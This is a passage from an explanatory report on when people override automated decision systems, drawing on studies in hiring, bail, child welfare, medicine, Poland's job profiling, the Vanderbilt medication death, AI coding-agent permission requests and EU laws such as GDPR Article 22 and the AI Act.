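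The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by almost 6% overall. However, merchants made better decisions than the tool for products whose sales were still growing, and worse ones for mature and declining products. This is probably because the tool has only a short sales history for a growing product, while a merchant may already know why customers want it. The retailer could therefore keep overrides for growing products and restrict them for the rest.

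### Call screeners and a faulty score

The software in the hiring, bail and retail studies was working normally, but a risk-scoring tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had a technical fault. Screeners on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 they began to receive a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the risk to the child. The tool marked the highest-risk cases as mandatory investigations, although screeners could still decline them with a supervisor's approval. Because of the fault, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, and the tool displayed some scores that were too high or too low.

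De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later worked out the correct scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They used 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those the law required the county to investigate. The screeners investigated 66% of the cases the tool had marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake.

The screeners were even better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers who visited these families opened a case for more than half of those that should have scored higher and 15% of the others, which suggests that the screeners had good reason for concern.

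The screeners took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but afterwards they chose more high-risk cases and fewer low-risk ones. They could also listen to the caller and open the county's records, which still held the correct information, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all this helped but could not test how much, and they wonder whether newer screeners would do as well.

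The study measures the screeners' decisions against the score the tool should have displayed, which is only an estimate of the danger to a child. The screeners also still investigated most of the families the tool had marked by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. People may correct some of a system's errors and accept others.

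The Allegheny County results are compatible with those from the bail court. The screeners had another source for the facts the faulty tool had lost, whereas the judges were mostly reinterpreting a report that the algorithm had already summarised well. The same screeners might do worse than the tool when it worked properly.

### Testing for private information

An expert may know one decisive fact and misjudge everything else, so comparing her accuracy with the system's does not reveal whether she has useful information. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test for such information. Suppose a doctor admitted one of two patients with identical recorded data and sent the other home, and one of the two later had a serious problem. If doctors know nothing relevant beyond the recorded data, they are as likely to have admitted the wrong patient as the right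 one. Over many such pairs, swapping the two decisions should therefore remove errors about as often as it adds them.

The researchers tried this on 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Hospitals often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure, into a number from 0 to 23. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical data, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two. A result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The doctors therefore knew something useful that the nine facts did not contain, so no algorithm restricted to those facts could fully replace them.

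In the other 956 pairs, the swap made no difference because the two decisions or the two outcomes were the same. The test can detect private information but does not measure its value. The doctors did poorly on simple accuracy.

| Who is admitted | Share of patients admitted | Patients with a serious outcome who are admitted | Other patients who are sent home | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
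| Doctors' choice | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% | 66% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

The last rule is by far the most accurate, but it would send home 27% of the patients who were in danger. An unnecessary night in hospital and a missed haemorrhage lower accuracy by the same amount. The doctors evidently thought a missed haemorrhage was worse, and admitted many people to be safe.

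In a follow-up, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), Alur, Laine and colleagues asked which patients benefit from a doctor's opinion. They sorted patients into seven groups within which a simple algorithm could not usefully distinguish one patient from another. Adding the doctor's decision did not significantly improve predictions overall, but in some groups it clearly helped distinguish patients in danger from those who were not.

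This allows a hospital to use doctors only where they add most. One policy the researchers tested left a single group of patients to the doctors and automated the other 86% of decisions. It admitted 53.6% of the patients who did not need admission, compared with 77% under the doctors, but it also admitted fewer of the patients in danger, 97.4% instead of 99.7%. If 420 of every 1,000 patients are in danger, as in this hospital system, the policy avoids about 136 unnecessary admissions and misses about 10 additional serious cases. It is an improvement only if a missed case is less than 14 times as bad as an unnecessary admission. Alur and colleagues warn that the policy may be unsuitable for real use because, under medical guidelines, such rules should catch at least 99% of serious cases.

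In another test for private information among the bail judges, Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted the judges' release decisions from the facts available to the original algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model's predictions of their decisions, so they were probably making good use of other information. The weaker judges did worse than the model's predictions of their decisions, which suggests that whatever they added to the recorded facts was mostly noise.

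The results of all these tests depend on what information the algorithm receives. A doctor who does better than an algorithm given only nine facts may lose that advantage to a newer system that can also read her notes and question the patient.

### What has better AI changed?

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Combining them tended to help where the people were more accurate than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was more accurate. The experiments were published between 2020 and 2023, and most of the AI systems in them were far weaker than today's.

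Such averages also hide differences between people and between working conditions. Angelova and colleagues (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) showed that a minority of people can make better decisions by overriding, even where overriding makes the average person's decisions worse. They also cite an experiment in which AI predictions helped radiologists make more correct decisions, on average, only when the radiologists also had information about the patient's background.

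Microsoft published a newer comparison in *Science* on 22 October 2026, which Microsoft AI summarised in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

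These totals limit how often a physician should be right when she and the AI disagree. In 100 of the hard cases, the AI was wrong in 17. If the physician was right in all 17, the most favourable assumption for her, then she was right in only 19 of the other 83, and the AI alone was right in 64. So when exactly one of them was right, it was the AI in at least 64 of 81 cases, or 79%. For the emergency cases, the same calculation gives at least 73%.

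If an AI diagnoses more accurately than a physician who has the same information, she should rarely replace its diagnosis merely because she prefers her own. If she overrode it every time they disagreed, her patients would get no benefit from its greater accuracy. She can still treat a disagreement as a reason to order another test.

However, the physicians in the simulation had no patient to examine, so they had little chance to know anything the AI could not find out. A doctor on a ward might notice that a blood sample is labelled with another patient's name, and the Microsoft results are no reason for her to accept a diagnosis based on that sample.

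She may not need to override the AI, though. Meehl's sociologist had no way to enter a broken leg into the formula, but a doctor can tell a language model about the mislabelled sample and ask it to reconsider. An override is still necessary if the model sticks to a conclusion that the new fact rules out, if there is no time to explain, or if the software accepts only fixed inputs, like the South African bank check.

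### Ordinary cases and rare disasters

Software that is better than people on ordinary cases can still occasionally make a mistake that no person would. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics* describes a textbook that pricing algorithms offered for $23 million. In another incident, software priced thousands of products at £0.01, and many small sellers lost up to £100,000.

Suppose a shop's merchants override 5,000 prices a year and lose an average of £4 each time, or £20,000 in total. If one override also prevents a mistake that would have cost £100,000, the shop is £80,000 better off overall. A researcher who examined a random 500 of the year's overrides would have about a 90% chance of missing that one and concluding that overrides lose money.

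Larger studies have the same difficulty. If some kind of disaster never occurs in the bail study's 37,855 cases, we can be 95% confident only that it happens less often than about once in 12,600 cases. At that rate, a single monthly check of the 15 million people on the South African grant system could produce nearly 1,200 such disasters.

The mere possibility of disaster does not justify every override, because operators also have to notice it. Let *f* be the share of cases in which the system fails badly, *d* the share of these failures that operators catch, and *G* the harm that each catch prevents. Let *a* be the share of sound decisions that operators wrongly override, and *L* the harm each of those overrides does. Allowing overrides reduces harm if

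*f* × *d* × *G* > (1 − *f*) × *a* × *L*.

Suppose operators catch 60% of failures and wrongly override 3% of sound decisions. If both mistakes do equal harm, overrides are worthwhile only if the system fails in more than about 4.8% of cases. If a failure does 100 times as much harm as a wrong override, that threshold falls to about 0.05%.

The studies of hiring, bail and retail mainly show how much harm routine overrides do when the software is working, which is the right-hand side of the formula. The Allegheny study provides some evidence about *d*, for one kind of fault and one group of workers. None of these studies estimates how often the software fails disastrously.

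An organisation can also improve the balance without waiting for better estimates. A shop could let merchants change only prices far from a product's usual price. They would still catch the £0.01 error but could no longer make thousands of small, costly adjustments. The shop could also have the software block such prices automatically, which would help with this error but not with one nobody had anticipated.

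### Which data would settle the question?

An agency could start by having operators record, before the outcome is known, whether they are overriding because of a new fact or because they judge the same facts differently. If overrides based on new facts usually turn out well and the others badly, the agency has good grounds to restrict the others. If it averages both kinds together, it may miss a few excellent overrides among many poor ones.

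An agency would also need to know what would have happened if its officers had decided differently. The car-parts retailer could find out by random assignment, but an agency should not randomly refuse food benefits to people whose explanations its officers have accepted. It could pay them all and thoroughly investigate a random sample. It should also investigate a sample of the people whose explanations officers rejected, and pay those who turn out to qualify. The agency would then learn about both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected explanations without withholding any payments for the research.

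For rare failures, an agency could add invented cases containing known faults to its officers' ordinary work, making sure that no real payment depends on them. If officers caught 120 of 200 planted faults, the estimate of *d* would be 60%, give or take about 7 percentage points. The planted cases would have to be infrequent, since officers who expect a fault every hour will look harder than they normally do. They should also include several kinds of fault, because an officer who always notices a missing record may never notice a wrong definition of income.

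It is still unknown how often the system fails badly, and one agency may take years to find out. If the rate were one in 100,000, an agency with 100,000 cases a year would expect one bad failure a year and would have about a 37% chance of seeing none. Ten agencies of that size that used the same software and shared their records would expect ten. They would have to start counting again after each major change, because a new version may fail less often or in different cases.

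## Why do some overrides go unused and others become routine?

An override helps only if people use it at the right times. Job counsellors in Poland almost never used the one in their software, while nurses at a hospital in Nashville, Tennessee, used one so often that it no longer felt like an exception. Both habits resulted in large part from how each organisation had arranged the work.

### Poland's job-seeker profiles

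In 2014, Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three "profiles" using a score that was supposed to show how easily each person could find work. Software calculated the score from the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the rest during an interview. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. People in the third, about a third of the unemployed, were shut out of most programmes and could not appeal.

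Counsellors could change the profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2018), in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite early ministry figures showing that 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once, but that they had changed only 0.58% of all profiles. That is one or two changes for the average counsellor, who was responsible for 234 people. Later figures were also low, below 4%.

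Counsellors had little time, with interviews averaging 5.2 minutes in December 2014. One short-staffed office allowed about seven minutes each for 60 to 70 people a day. To change a profile, a counsellor also had to type a justification, and a message warned that the system recorded every change. The ministry could check these changes. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, staff feared repercussions if a supervisor later questioned a decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor's 2025 report on human oversight adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

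Counsellors did not have to explain accepting the computer's profile, and only disagreeing with it would attract attention. A counsellor who thought the profile was wrong therefore had good personal reasons to leave it unchanged.

Counsellors rarely overrode the system, but that doesn't show that they trusted it or that its profiles were accurate. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. The ministry had adjusted the scoring until it divided people in a pilot into shares of roughly 20%, 60% and 20%, without studying who went on to find jobs.

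Some counsellors also got round the system without using the override. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor entered "too much competition" or "lack of job-seeking skills" instead. Another strategy was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score, which could exclude that person from most kinds of help. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), a later study by the same researchers, concluded that policy and organisational factors contributed to the reluctance to override, alongside such hidden workarounds. The ministry's count of overrides did not include the workarounds, so the ministry could not learn from them or stop the harmful ones.

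The government abolished profiling in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not a minister, should have specified which personal data profiling could use.

### Automation bias

*How Context Matters*, a newer study of the Polish system, argues that earlier research concentrated on the mental limitations that make people rely too much on computers and neglected the workplace. But those limitations also affect people whose managers have not told them to agree with the computer.

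In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
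|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so it does not show whether the radiologists would have done better alone. Suppose inexperienced radiologists rate 70% of images correctly without help. On the figures above, the suggestions would improve their overall accuracy as long as fewer than about 16% were wrong. In the second part of the experiment, 30% were wrong. That rate is useful for studying mistakes but a poor guide to how often a good system would cause them.

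Experience may protect people better in some tasks than in others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which carried false AI findings. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false findings completely normal 19 times out of 30 without AI, but only seven times with it. Very experienced readers did so 19 times in both conditions. With so few readers, this is weak evidence that experts are immune, especially since the experts in the mammography experiment were not.

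In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and medical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats such findings as signals that need confirmation. The review also describes a large Swedish trial in which AI support raised breast cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. People prone to automation bias can therefore still do better with a good system than without it.

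### Losing the skill to take over

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a longer-term problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job they can and leave the operator the parts that are too difficult to automate. They also ask her to monitor the computer, which they installed because it does the job better than she does. She gets less practice, so her skill declines even though the unusual cases left to her require more of it.

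Some recent evidence comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a study that Sánchez reviews, the share of examinations without AI in which doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. The study only compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them. If AI caused the whole drop, it reduced the doctors' detection rate without AI by about a fifth.

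A hospital could have doctors work without AI from time to time, but some patients would be worse off. In another trial in the review, AI raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. If a hospital saw the same difference and switched the AI off for one examination in ten, its average detection rate would fall by about 1.4 percentage points. That loss might be acceptable if the AI sometimes failed for weeks, but not if a backup system could always replace it.

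Vehicle operators may also have to take over immediately. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, cites research in which drivers needed about 10 seconds to regain basic control of a self-driving car and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. When ice disrupted the airspeed readings on Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots failed to recover from a stall, and all 228 people on board died. According to the European Union report, the pilots had not been adequately trained to fly without automation in that situation.

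### Rubber stamps and blame

Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for an otherwise automated system in which a person rubber-stamps the decisions. Signs include an operator who is poorly qualified, has too little time, information or support, has to adapt to the system instead of the reverse, or carries a lot of legal liability. Wagner expects that operators with real authority will regularly change decisions, and suspects that those who very rarely disagree have too little authority.

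Border officers can fall into this position when an algorithm picks out passengers to search. An officer may be free in theory to ignore a suggestion, but Wagner thinks this is highly unlikely in practice, partly because police use the searches to test the algorithm. Poland's counsellors also fit much of the description, though they had more influence than someone who only rubber-stamps decisions, because they chose how to ask the interview questions and which answers to enter.

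The person who approves the decision may also take the blame for it, becoming what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish called a "moral crumple zone." She named it after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because the operator takes blame that would otherwise damage the technology's reputation.

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Her inattention mattered, but according to the European Union report, US investigators also criticised Uber for not doing enough to keep its drivers attentive. Blaming only her would not have made the job less dull or stopped the next driver from using a phone.

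### The medication death at Vanderbilt

On 26 December 2017, Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, was about to have a scan. A doctor had prescribed her the sedative Versed. The nurse RaDonda Vaught typed "VE" into an automated medicine cabinet but did not find the drug, because the cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam.

Vaught then used the override, which gave her access to drugs that nobody had prescribed for Murphey. She typed "VE" again and took vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including the breathing muscles. Versed is a liquid, but vecuronium comes as a powder that a nurse has to mix, and the cap of the vial warned that it was a paralysing agent. Vaught missed these signs, injected the drug and left Murphey unmonitored. Murphey died the next day.

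Vaught told the state nursing board that nurses at Vanderbilt used the override every day, even to get a bag of fluids. The hospital had recently introduced a new records system, and nurses were using overrides to get around delays at the cabinets. A hospital pharmacist later testified that Vanderbilt had fixed the technical problems weeks before Murphey's death. But after weeks of daily use, nurses may keep using an override out of habit.

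Vanderbilt's doctors reported the death to the medical examiner without mentioning vecuronium, and the hospital settled privately with the family. Federal inspectors investigated only after an anonymous tip in 2018. Prosecutors charged Vaught but not the hospital. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

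Vaught had more control than most people in a moral crumple zone, since she could have read the label, but her conviction did not make the cabinet safer. If the search had required five letters, typing "VERSE" would not have brought up vecuronium. The hospital could also have let nurses override the cabinet for fluids but required a second person for drugs that stop a patient's breathing.

Prosecutions may also discourage staff from reporting their mistakes. Wagner points to the European Union's aviation rules, which call for a "just culture". These rules protect people from punishment for decisions that fit their training and experience, but not for gross negligence or deliberate violations. People could still disagree about whether such rules would protect Vaught.

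### Drug alerts and emergency access

Doctors override computer warnings about drugs even more routinely. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software may warn of an allergy, a dangerous combination or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a research review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts.

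Doctors are right to override many alerts. A patient may have taken both drugs safely for years, or the "allergy" on file may be an upset stomach. But each unnecessary alert leads the doctor to expect another, a problem known as alert fatigue. If only one alert in 50 matters, a doctor who gets 25 a day will see an important one about every two days, after dismissing about 49 others.

Break-glass access to medical records can become routine for a similar reason. A 2006 study by Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg examined access logs from Norwegian hospitals that allowed it. In one month, staff used it for about half of the patients whose records they opened, and more than 40% of users relied on it. The normal permissions probably did not match the work, since patients move between wards and many staff work in more than one. An employee who opened records out of curiosity could then go unnoticed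 among thousands of colleagues who used break-glass access to do their jobs.

Training doctors and nurses to use these exceptions less would only make their work harder. The hospital should first widen normal permissions to cover common legitimate needs, so that the remaining exceptions are few enough to review.

### Approving an AI agent's requests

People who use AI agents now face a similar stream of interruptions. A coding agent may ask for permission before it edits a file, runs a command or connects to a website. In 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. The approval rate doesn't measure how carefully users read the requests, because most are probably harmless and a user who checked every one might approve just as many.

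In Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That could be a sensible use of their attention, although an interruption comes too late if the agent has already deleted something important.

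Another option is to remove unnecessary requests. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a sandbox, which confines the agent to certain files and network connections, reduced permission requests by 84% in its own use. Suppose a user receives 1,000 requests, one of which is dangerous. If the sandbox removes 840 harmless ones, the user has to find the dangerous one among 160. This is still tedious, but the user can spend about six times as long on each request in the same total time.

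### What does an override rate show?

Override rates can be misleading because they don't measure whether the overrides were appropriate. Nanji and colleagues studied about 157,000 drug alerts for outpatients in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014). Doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney problems. In a sample of the overrides, the researchers judged 92% of those for allergies appropriate, but only 12% of those for kidney problems.

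In terms of the system's error rate (*f*) and the shares of its mistakes (*d*) and sound decisions (*a*) that operators override, the override rate is

*f* × *d* + (1 − *f*) × *a*.

The invented offices below show how different situations can produce the same rate.

| Office | System's mistakes (*f*) | Mistakes overridden (*d*) | Sound decisions overridden (*a*) | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
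| North | 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 1% |
| South | 20% | 4% | 0.25% | 1% |
| East | 40% | 95% | 3% | 40% |
| West | 2% | 95% | 39% | 40% |

The North office has a good system and alert staff, while staff in the South office let through almost all the mistakes of a bad system. Staff in the East office are correcting the mistakes of a system that probably should not be in use, and those in the West office are making a working system's results worse. An override rate near zero is a reason to investigate, as Wagner suggests, and so is a sudden change in the rate or a large difference between similar offices. But if a manager sets a target for the rate, staff will make enough overrides to meet it, whether or not the cases justify them.

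Reviewers should instead estimate *d* and *a* by examining accepted decisions as well as overrides. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year and operators override 100. Reviewers check all 100 overrides and find 80 justified. They also check a random 400 of the 9,900 accepted decisions and find 20 wrong, or 5%, which suggests that about 495 accepted decisions were wrong. Operators therefore caught about 80 of 575 mistakes, or 14%, while overriding only 0.2% of sound decisions. With a sample of this size, the true share caught could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 22%, but even 22% is low.

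Other records can help explain why an override is rarely or routinely used. If operators approve complicated cases in three seconds, they are probably not reading them. If they often enter data that doesn't match the applicant's papers, they may be working around the system, as Poland's counsellors did. A hospital can measure how often drug alerts lead doctors to change a prescription, and whether patients came to harm when doctors ignored an alert.

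### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets out four conditions for operators, which the European Union report adopts. Operators need a means of intervening, the information to judge the system's decisions, the agency to override them, and "fitting intentions", meaning that they try to prevent harm to the people affected.

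| Condition | Poland's job centres | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Means | The software let counsellors change a profile | The override opened the cabinet |
| Information | A few minutes with each person, and a form that left out homelessness | The vial named the drug and carried a warning |
| Agency | Weak, because of surveillance, workload and some managers | Strong, because nurses used the override daily |
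| Intentions | Mixed, because helping a job-seeker could bring trouble for the counsellor | Vaught meant to give the prescribed sedative |

The conditions that Sterz and colleagues present as necessary for effective oversight explain the failure in Poland much better than the one at Vanderbilt. Vaught had the means, information, agency and good intentions, but she did not check what she had taken. Organisations also need to limit overrides that are too easy to use.

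People's intentions are also hard to separate from their employer's goals. Robodebt's staff worked under targets that rewarded the number of debt notices. The European Commission's research centre had 1,400 professionals make hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI system or a biased one. The centre reported that participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and that employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

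### Which remedies have researchers tested?

The European Union report recommends giving operators enough time, decent working conditions, training and protection from punishment for overriding, as well as regular outside audits of how they use the system. It supports much of this advice with examples of failures, which show plausible causes but not how much each remedy would help. Researchers have tested some of the narrower remedies.

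Training seems to work better when it shows people the system failing. The report cites research in which this reduced automation bias. General lessons about AI may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice still misled doctors trained in AI literacy.

Explanations have produced mixed results, as they can help people check a mistake or make it more convincing. In one study, they reduced over-reliance when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and participants had an incentive to get it right. But in an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations with simple explanations made their choices less accurate.

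Operators can also record their own judgement before they see the computer's output. According to the report, this can reduce automation bias in radiology. It also gives reviewers a direct measure of how often operators change their minds after seeing the output, and in which direction. But it takes longer, which would remove much of the benefit of a system that an agency bought to save time.

Airport security uses software that occasionally inserts a fake weapon into an X-ray image and then tells the screener whether she spotted it. This gives her practice at finding something she might otherwise never see. A second reviewer may also help, particularly if she decides without knowing what the first one chose.

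Dratsch suggested three remedies for radiology, according to the Radiological Society of North America: showing the probability of each AI output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. In the Polish case, counsellors had to justify changing a profile but not accepting a wrong one, which suggests that accountability can backfire if it applies only to people who disagree with the computer.

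An agency with many offices could test whether staff override less often because only overrides are scrutinized. Half of its offices, chosen at random, would require a written reason only for overrides, as in Poland. The others would also require one for a random sample of accepted decisions, and supervisors would review both kinds equally. If one-sided scrutiny had been discouraging overrides, they should rise in the second group, and an independent check of the cases would show whether the additional overrides were justified.

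## What does the law require?

Whether operators have a usable override depends partly on the law. Laws in Europe and North America now require human involvement in many automated decisions. Some require a person to act before the decision, while others require human involvement only if the affected person asks for it. The laws also differ on whether the human involved must be able to change the result, whether anyone must record the reasons, and who can enforce the duty.

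### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law since 2018, applies to decisions made by software using personal data, whether the software follows fixed rules or uses a trained model. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, as when a bank refuses a loan. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

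An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. These rights do not automatically extend to decisions that a law authorises. That law must contain "suitable measures", which may be weaker. Welfare agencies usually act under such a law, so someone refused a loan can have a firmer right to human intervention under Article 22 than someone refused a benefit.

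Article 22 does not specify how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require the review to be more than a token gesture and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. An official who approves 400 refusals an hour would not meet that standard.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders scores predicting whether a person will repay. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her a general outline, withheld the rest as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. If only the lender's refusal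 had counted as a decision, she could not have gotten an explanation from anyone, because the lender did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it.

The ruling could apply to many offices where an official signs the decision but almost always follows a contractor's score. But the court set no percentage for "draws strongly", and a low override rate alone would not prove that an official's decisions meet that standard.

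In February 2025 the same court ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied, and that a complicated formula is not enough. People can enforce these rights by complaining to a national data protection authority or by suing. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined.

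### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

Article 22 still had its original wording in early December 2026, but the EU is considering an amendment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it to say that a significant decision "may be" fully automated where one of the three exceptions applies. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

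The Commission also wanted the contract exception to apply even if a person could have made the decision. At present, a borrower can argue that automation is not "necessary" for a loan because bank staff could assess the application, but that argument would fail under the proposal. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) warned in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that companies could then justify automation simply because their business model depends on it.

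The member states at first resisted the changes to Article 22. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that their opening compromise appeared to have removed them. But the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised draft dated 21 May, again contains an amendment. It still words the article as a right not to be subject to automated decisions and keeps the right to human intervention, but its explanatory notes let a company automate a contract decision that a human could also take. The dispute is therefore mainly about when a company may leave people out of the initial decision, since both sides would let the customer ask for human intervention afterwards.

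The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. Talks on a final text can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

### The AI Act's override and stop button

The EU's AI Act describes the operator's powers in much more detail. Article 14 requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can

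- understand what the system can and cannot do, and interpret its output
- remain aware of automation bias
- decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

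Neither article requires a person to check every decision. An agency could comply even if its overseers only watched a screen and let thousands of refusals through, provided they were able to intervene. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

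The Act's record-keeping rules also fall short of requiring documented overrides. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and the organisations using them must keep the logs for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, the log must identify the people who checked the match. For other systems, the Act does not expressly require anyone to record that an officer overrode an output, or why.

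The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. But the Act does not treat a program as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging or a bank check like South Africa's. The GDPR would cover both in the EU.

Article 14 does not yet apply. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but days before that date the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits agency that installs a system in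 November 2027 and leaves its design alone could therefore run it for two years and nine months without meeting the Act's oversight requirements. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards appear, so companies should not plan on a further delay.

The same regulation softened the Act's training duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now have to take measures to support that knowledge. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), those who use high-risk systems must still ensure that the people overseeing those systems are competent.

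National regulators will enforce most of these duties. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it can inspect premises, order changes and impose fines. An agency that uses such a system stays under its national regulator. Someone affected by a decision can complain to the regulator and, for most high-risk uses, can ask the agency to explain what part the AI played. That right depends on the high-risk classification, so it too will probably not apply until December 2027. The Act gives them no right to have the decision reversed.

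### Platform workers and banned users

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers people such as delivery riders and drivers who find work through apps, goes further than either law. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer any request for a review within two weeks. It must also employ enough people with the authority to override automated decisions, and may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. The Polish job counsellors who feared trouble for changing a profile had no comparable protection.

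Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive binds governments and generally cannot be enforced directly against a private company, so a rider in a country that missed the deadline has to wait for the national law or rely on the GDPR.

People who lose a social media account have a weaker right under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. The platform must state its reasons, accept complaints for at least six months, and decide them under the supervision of qualified staff, not solely by automated means. Europeans wrongly banned from Instagram can therefore ask for more than the Oversight Board wanted from Meta, since the Board was willing to let better AI handle many appeals. The law sets no standard for how closely staff must review each complaint.

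### Britain, Canada and the United States

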